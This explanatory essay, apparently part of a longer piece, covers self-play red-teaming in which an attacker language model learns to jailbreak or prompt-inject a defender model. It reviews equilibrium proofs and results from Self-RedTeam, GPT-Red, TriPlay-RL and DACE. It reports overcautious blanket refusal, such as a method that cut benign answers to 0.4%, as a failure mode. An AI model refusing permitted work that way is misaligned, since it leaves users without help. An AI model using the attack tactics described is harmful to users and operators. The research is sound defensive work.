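A proposer of mathematics problems can leave out a whole type of problem and still help train a useful solver. Gaps matter more in safety training, because a user who wants harmful answers needs only one kind of prompt that reliably produces them. Several research groups now use self-play to look for such prompts. One language model, the attacker, writes prompts meant to produce a harmful answer, and another, the defender, responds to them.

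*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely. The paper's system, Self-RedTeam, first appeared in 2025.

### The theorem and its proof

In the theorem's game, the attacker chooses a prompt and the defender writes a response. A separate reward model scores the response −1 if it is unsafe and between 0 and 1 if it is safe. A refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it scores 0. The defender tries to raise the average score V, and the attacker tries to lower it.

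The proof has three steps:

1. A defender that refuses everything scores 0 against any attacker. At an equilibrium V must therefore be at least 0, because otherwise the defender would gain by switching to refusals.
2. Suppose the defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt. An attacker that always sent this prompt would bring the score down to −1.
3. The attacker would then gain at least 1 by switching to that prompt, so the pair was not at an equilibrium.

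This proof has the same structure as the Alice and Bob proof but requires less of the policies. Bob needed a separate table entry for every target, whereas the defender only has to be able to refuse everything, which is easy for a neural network. The attacker has to be able to send any single prompt every time.

The equilibrium doesn't have to be exact either. If neither player can gain more than ε by any change of policy, V is at least −ε, and the average score on any single prompt is at least

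$$V - \varepsilon \;\ge\; -2\varepsilon.$$

If ε = 0.01 and refusing is the defender's only safe response to a prompt, the defender answers that prompt unsafely at most 2% of the time.

When the defender's answers are random, as a language model's usually are, the proof limits only the average score on each prompt, so individual answers can still be unsafe. Suppose the attacker always sends a prompt to which the best response is a refusal, so V is 0. On another prompt, the defender gives a helpful answer worth 0.5 three quarters of the time and an unsafe answer worth −1 otherwise. Its average score there is 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.125, so the attacker would lose by switching to that prompt. The pair is at an exact equilibrium, although one in four answers to the second prompt is unsafe.

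*MAGIC* (2026) closes this gap with a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which the defender must respond optimally to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. This equilibrium is harder to reach because the defender gets no direct training on prompts that are never sent.

### What the trained attacker can reach

The attacker in the proof can switch from any prompt to any other, but the one in Self-RedTeam rewrites a seed prompt from an existing collection. In Self-RedTeam, one network plays both attacker and defender under different instructions. It learns by small gradient steps, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

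With the published settings, the attacker writes about 13,000 prompts in a training run. A kind of prompt that it writes on average once in 100,000 attempts has only about a 12% chance of appearing during the run.

Liu and colleagues state in an appendix that the theorem describes a property of an equilibrium and is "not a guarantee of convergence to one". The theorem also covers only the zero-sum part of the reward. Training adds rewards for using the right format and for keeping harmful seeds harmful and benign seeds benign. Liu and colleagues treat these rewards as approximate limits on the policies each player may use, and argue that the theorem holds unchanged within those limits.

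The first step of that proof relies on a defender that refuses every prompt, but one of the limits forbids refusing benign prompts. The proof would instead need a defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers benign ones safely, and it is much less obvious that a given network can do this for every prompt.

### Blanket refusal

A defender that refuses every prompt satisfies the theorem. If the attacker sends only prompts to which refusal is the best response, neither player can gain by changing its policy, so the pair is at an exact Nash equilibrium. All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, so this defender gets the same score as a helpful one at equilibrium.

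To prevent this outcome, half of Self-RedTeam's seeds are benign prompts that resemble harmful ones. The defender's reward has one part for avoiding harm and another for refusing only when it should. If each part is worth 1 point, the totals are:

| Defender's response | Harmful prompt | Benign prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2 | 0 |
| Safe answer without refusing | 0 | 2 |
| Unsafe answer | −2 | 0 |

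The attacker's reward from this part of the game is the negative of the defender's. If every prompt were harmful, a defender that refused everything would earn the maximum of 2. With an equal mix of harmful and harmless prompts, that defender averages 1, while one that distinguishes between them still earns 2.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar zero-sum game but trains only on harmful goals. A refusal earns the defender the highest possible reward, so nothing in that reward discourages blanket refusal.

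This problem also occurs in practice. Liu and colleagues tested LLM-LAT, an existing safety-training method, on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The method nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the share of harmless test prompts that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. After training with Self-RedTeam, the share was about 95%.

Benign seeds alone weren't always enough. On another set of harmless prompts, a version of Self-RedTeam without a private reasoning step answered only 52.8%, while the full system, which also trains on ordinary instructions, answered 93.6%.

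### What a live opponent adds

Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a defender that never changed. A separate language model sorted the attacks into 35 known tactics, and 86.3% fell into a single one. When the defender trained too, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, and the attacks were 17.8% more diverse by a measure based on differences in meaning.

Once the attacker finds the tactic that succeeds most often against a fixed defender, its best response is to use that tactic every time. A defender that keeps training learns to resist the tactic, so the attacker has to look for another. Even so, the attacks against this defender were only as varied as an equal mix of 4.6 tactics, compared with 1.9 against the fixed defender.

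The paper's headline result is that self-play reduced attack success by up to 95%. This figure comes from the Llama model, whose rate of harmful answers to plain harmful requests fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On the same requests, the rate for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters fell from 2.2% to zero. Averaged over nine safety measures, the four models that had already had ordinary safety training improved by 33% to 45%.

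Prompts written to get around safety training remained much harder to resist. On one set of 2,000 such prompts, attacks on the same Qwen model succeeded 74.2% of the time before training and 37.2% afterwards. The success rate was 50.5% when only the defender trained, on a fixed collection of prompts, so training the attacker as well clearly helped.

However, updating the defender may only delay the attacker's loss of variety. In the experiments in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), attackers facing an updated defender stayed varied for longer, but the difference had disappeared by the 24th iteration. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) explains that this matters for safety because an attacker that repeats itself reveals a narrower range of the defender's failures.

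### A population of defenders

In July 2026, OpenAI described a much larger attacker, GPT-Red. It mainly uses prompt injection, which means putting instructions the user never gave into material that a model reads during a task. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*).

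In each episode, the defender works on an ordinary task and the attacker may edit one permitted piece of the task material. The attacker can test drafts on the defender before submitting one, so it can try many different attacks within an episode. The attacker earns a reward if its attack is valid and succeeds. The defender earns a reward if it resists the attack and completes its original task, so a defender that refuses to do anything earns nothing. The two rewards usually don't sum to zero, so the safe-defender theorem doesn't apply.

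In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The researchers therefore trained it against many defenders at once, including models that were robust to different kinds of attack.

An example shows why this can help. Suppose attack A succeeds 90% of the time against defender 1 and 10% against defender 2, while attack B does the reverse. An attacker that faces only defender 1 should always use A. If it faces both equally often, using either attack alone succeeds half the time, but an attacker that first identifies the defender can succeed 90% of the time.

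Wallace and colleagues tested whether GPT-Red adapts in this way by training an early version against nine frozen defenders and trying each successful attack on the other eight. Some of these attacks failed on other defenders, so the attacker had learned to exploit weaknesses of particular models. This supports the explanation, although the test did not include an attacker trained against a single defender for comparison.

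OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The researchers held out the stronger half of the attacks for testing, along with several collections of tasks and all of agentic coding. On these held-out tests, the model's average rate of resisting attacks rose above 50%, reaching as much as 89%. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a separate set written by people, although the grader mistakenly marked one as successful. The researchers nevertheless write that "robustness remains far from solved".

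### Rewarding the attacker for variety

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines several defenders with a direct penalty for repetition. The attacker loses reward when a new prompt resembles its earlier successful ones in wording or meaning. The main defender gets −1 for an unsafe response, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for a safe and helpful response, much as in the theorem's game. A third model judges the responses and is also trained.

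To measure what each part contributes, the researchers removed the penalty, the live opponents or both. A diversity score near 0 means that the attacks are almost identical:

| Attacker's training | Diversity score | Success against a weaker model | Success against a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live opponents and penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Live opponents only | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
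| Penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The live opponents mattered far more than the penalty. The least varied attacker was also the most successful against the weaker model. It had learned an attack that worked there and repeated it, but the same attack almost never worked on the stronger model.

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, argue that a penalty on similar text is easy to satisfy by rewording the same strategy. They divide attacks into 120 cells according to the type of harm and the style of the prompt. The attacker names a cell for each attack and earns a bonus if the attack makes the archive of successful attacks more evenly spread. If H is the entropy of the archive, the bonus is

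$$R = \max\left(0,\; \frac{H_{\text{after}} - H_{\text{before}}}{\text{largest increase any cell would give}}\right).$$

Suppose there were only four cells, containing 6, 2, 1 and 1 attacks. A new attack would earn no bonus in the first cell, 0.40 in the second, and 1 in either of the others. A failed attack still earns half the bonus, so unlike an ordinary success reward, the bonus encourages the attacker to try neglected cells before it has learned to succeed there.

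But the attacker still has to try the cell at least once. DACE makes this more likely by first training the attacker on examples spread across the styles within each type of harm. It also keeps old attacks and reuses some against the defender, choosing those likely to work or whose effect is uncertain.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model and removed these parts one at a time:

| Version | Cells covered | Success of 2,000 held-out attacks | Success of attacks from step 100 against the final defender |
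|---|---|---|---|
| Full DACE | 100% | 6.8% | 7.3% |
| No bonus for variety | 34.7% | 15.0% | 9.4% |
| No replay of old attacks | 99.1% | 16.0% | 24.5% |

Without the bonus, the attacker neglected most of the cells. Without replay, the defender became much more vulnerable to attacks it had already seen, as expected for a network whose shared parameters keep changing. Each ablation was a single run, but the difference on the held-out attacks is large compared with the variation among three full runs, whose results ranged from 6.2% to 7.6%.

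These figures depend on the judge that provided the training reward. When Yu and colleagues used two other judges, the success rate of the held-out attacks against DACE was 25.7% under both, instead of 6.8%. For a defender trained with MAGIC, it was 46.7% under one judge and 26.2% under the other, almost the same as for DACE. DACE still did better than MAGIC in 22 of 24 comparisons of attack success under these judges. The theorem also depends on the training reward, since "safe" there means safe according to the reward model.

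### How close the players are to equilibrium

The experiments are good evidence that a live attacker can make a model safer. But they don't show that training brings the players close to the theorem's equilibrium, and some results show that it doesn't.

If the defender always answers even one prompt unsafely, the bound of −2ε on a prompt's average score means that ε is at least 0.5, so at least one player could gain 0.5 or more, on a scale from −1 to 1, by changing its policy. Even according to DACE's own training judge, about 136 of the 2,000 held-out attacks succeeded. The test used a temperature of zero, at which a model normally gives the same answer every time, so the defender at that setting is far from an equilibrium of the theorem's game.

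The players' results against each other don't show this. By the end of training, Self-RedTeam's defender gave harmless answers to nearly all of its attacker's prompts. A low attack success rate can mean that the defender is strong or that the attacker has become weak.

MAGIC's attacker is an example of the second possibility. Yu and colleagues tested it on four models it had not trained against. Its average success rate was 33.5% before training, 43.9% halfway through, and 14.3% at the end. By then it succeeded only 3.8% of the time against its own defender, but it was too weak to be a good test of any defender. DACE's attacker reached 67.7% on the same four models, so this decline is avoidable.

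Covering all 120 cells also falls far short of covering all prompts. DACE trains on single prompts. When the researchers tested its defender in conversations with several turns, at least one of ten attacks succeeded for 79.1% of the harmful goals, down from 94.9% before training.

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) treats the global equilibrium as impossible to compute because the possible prompts are unlimited. It aims instead for a local equilibrium, in which a search around the current prompt finds almost no successful attacks. This is a more realistic goal for training, but it doesn't rule out successful attacks outside the area searched.

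GPT-Red's success rate of less than 4% against GPT-5.6, in scenarios from a public competition, has a similar limit. GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red's attacks, but GPT-Red had trained only against defenders up to GPT-5.5. The repaired KataGo also looked safe until its attacker trained further against it. The equivalent test would be to freeze GPT-5.6 and continue training GPT-Red against it.
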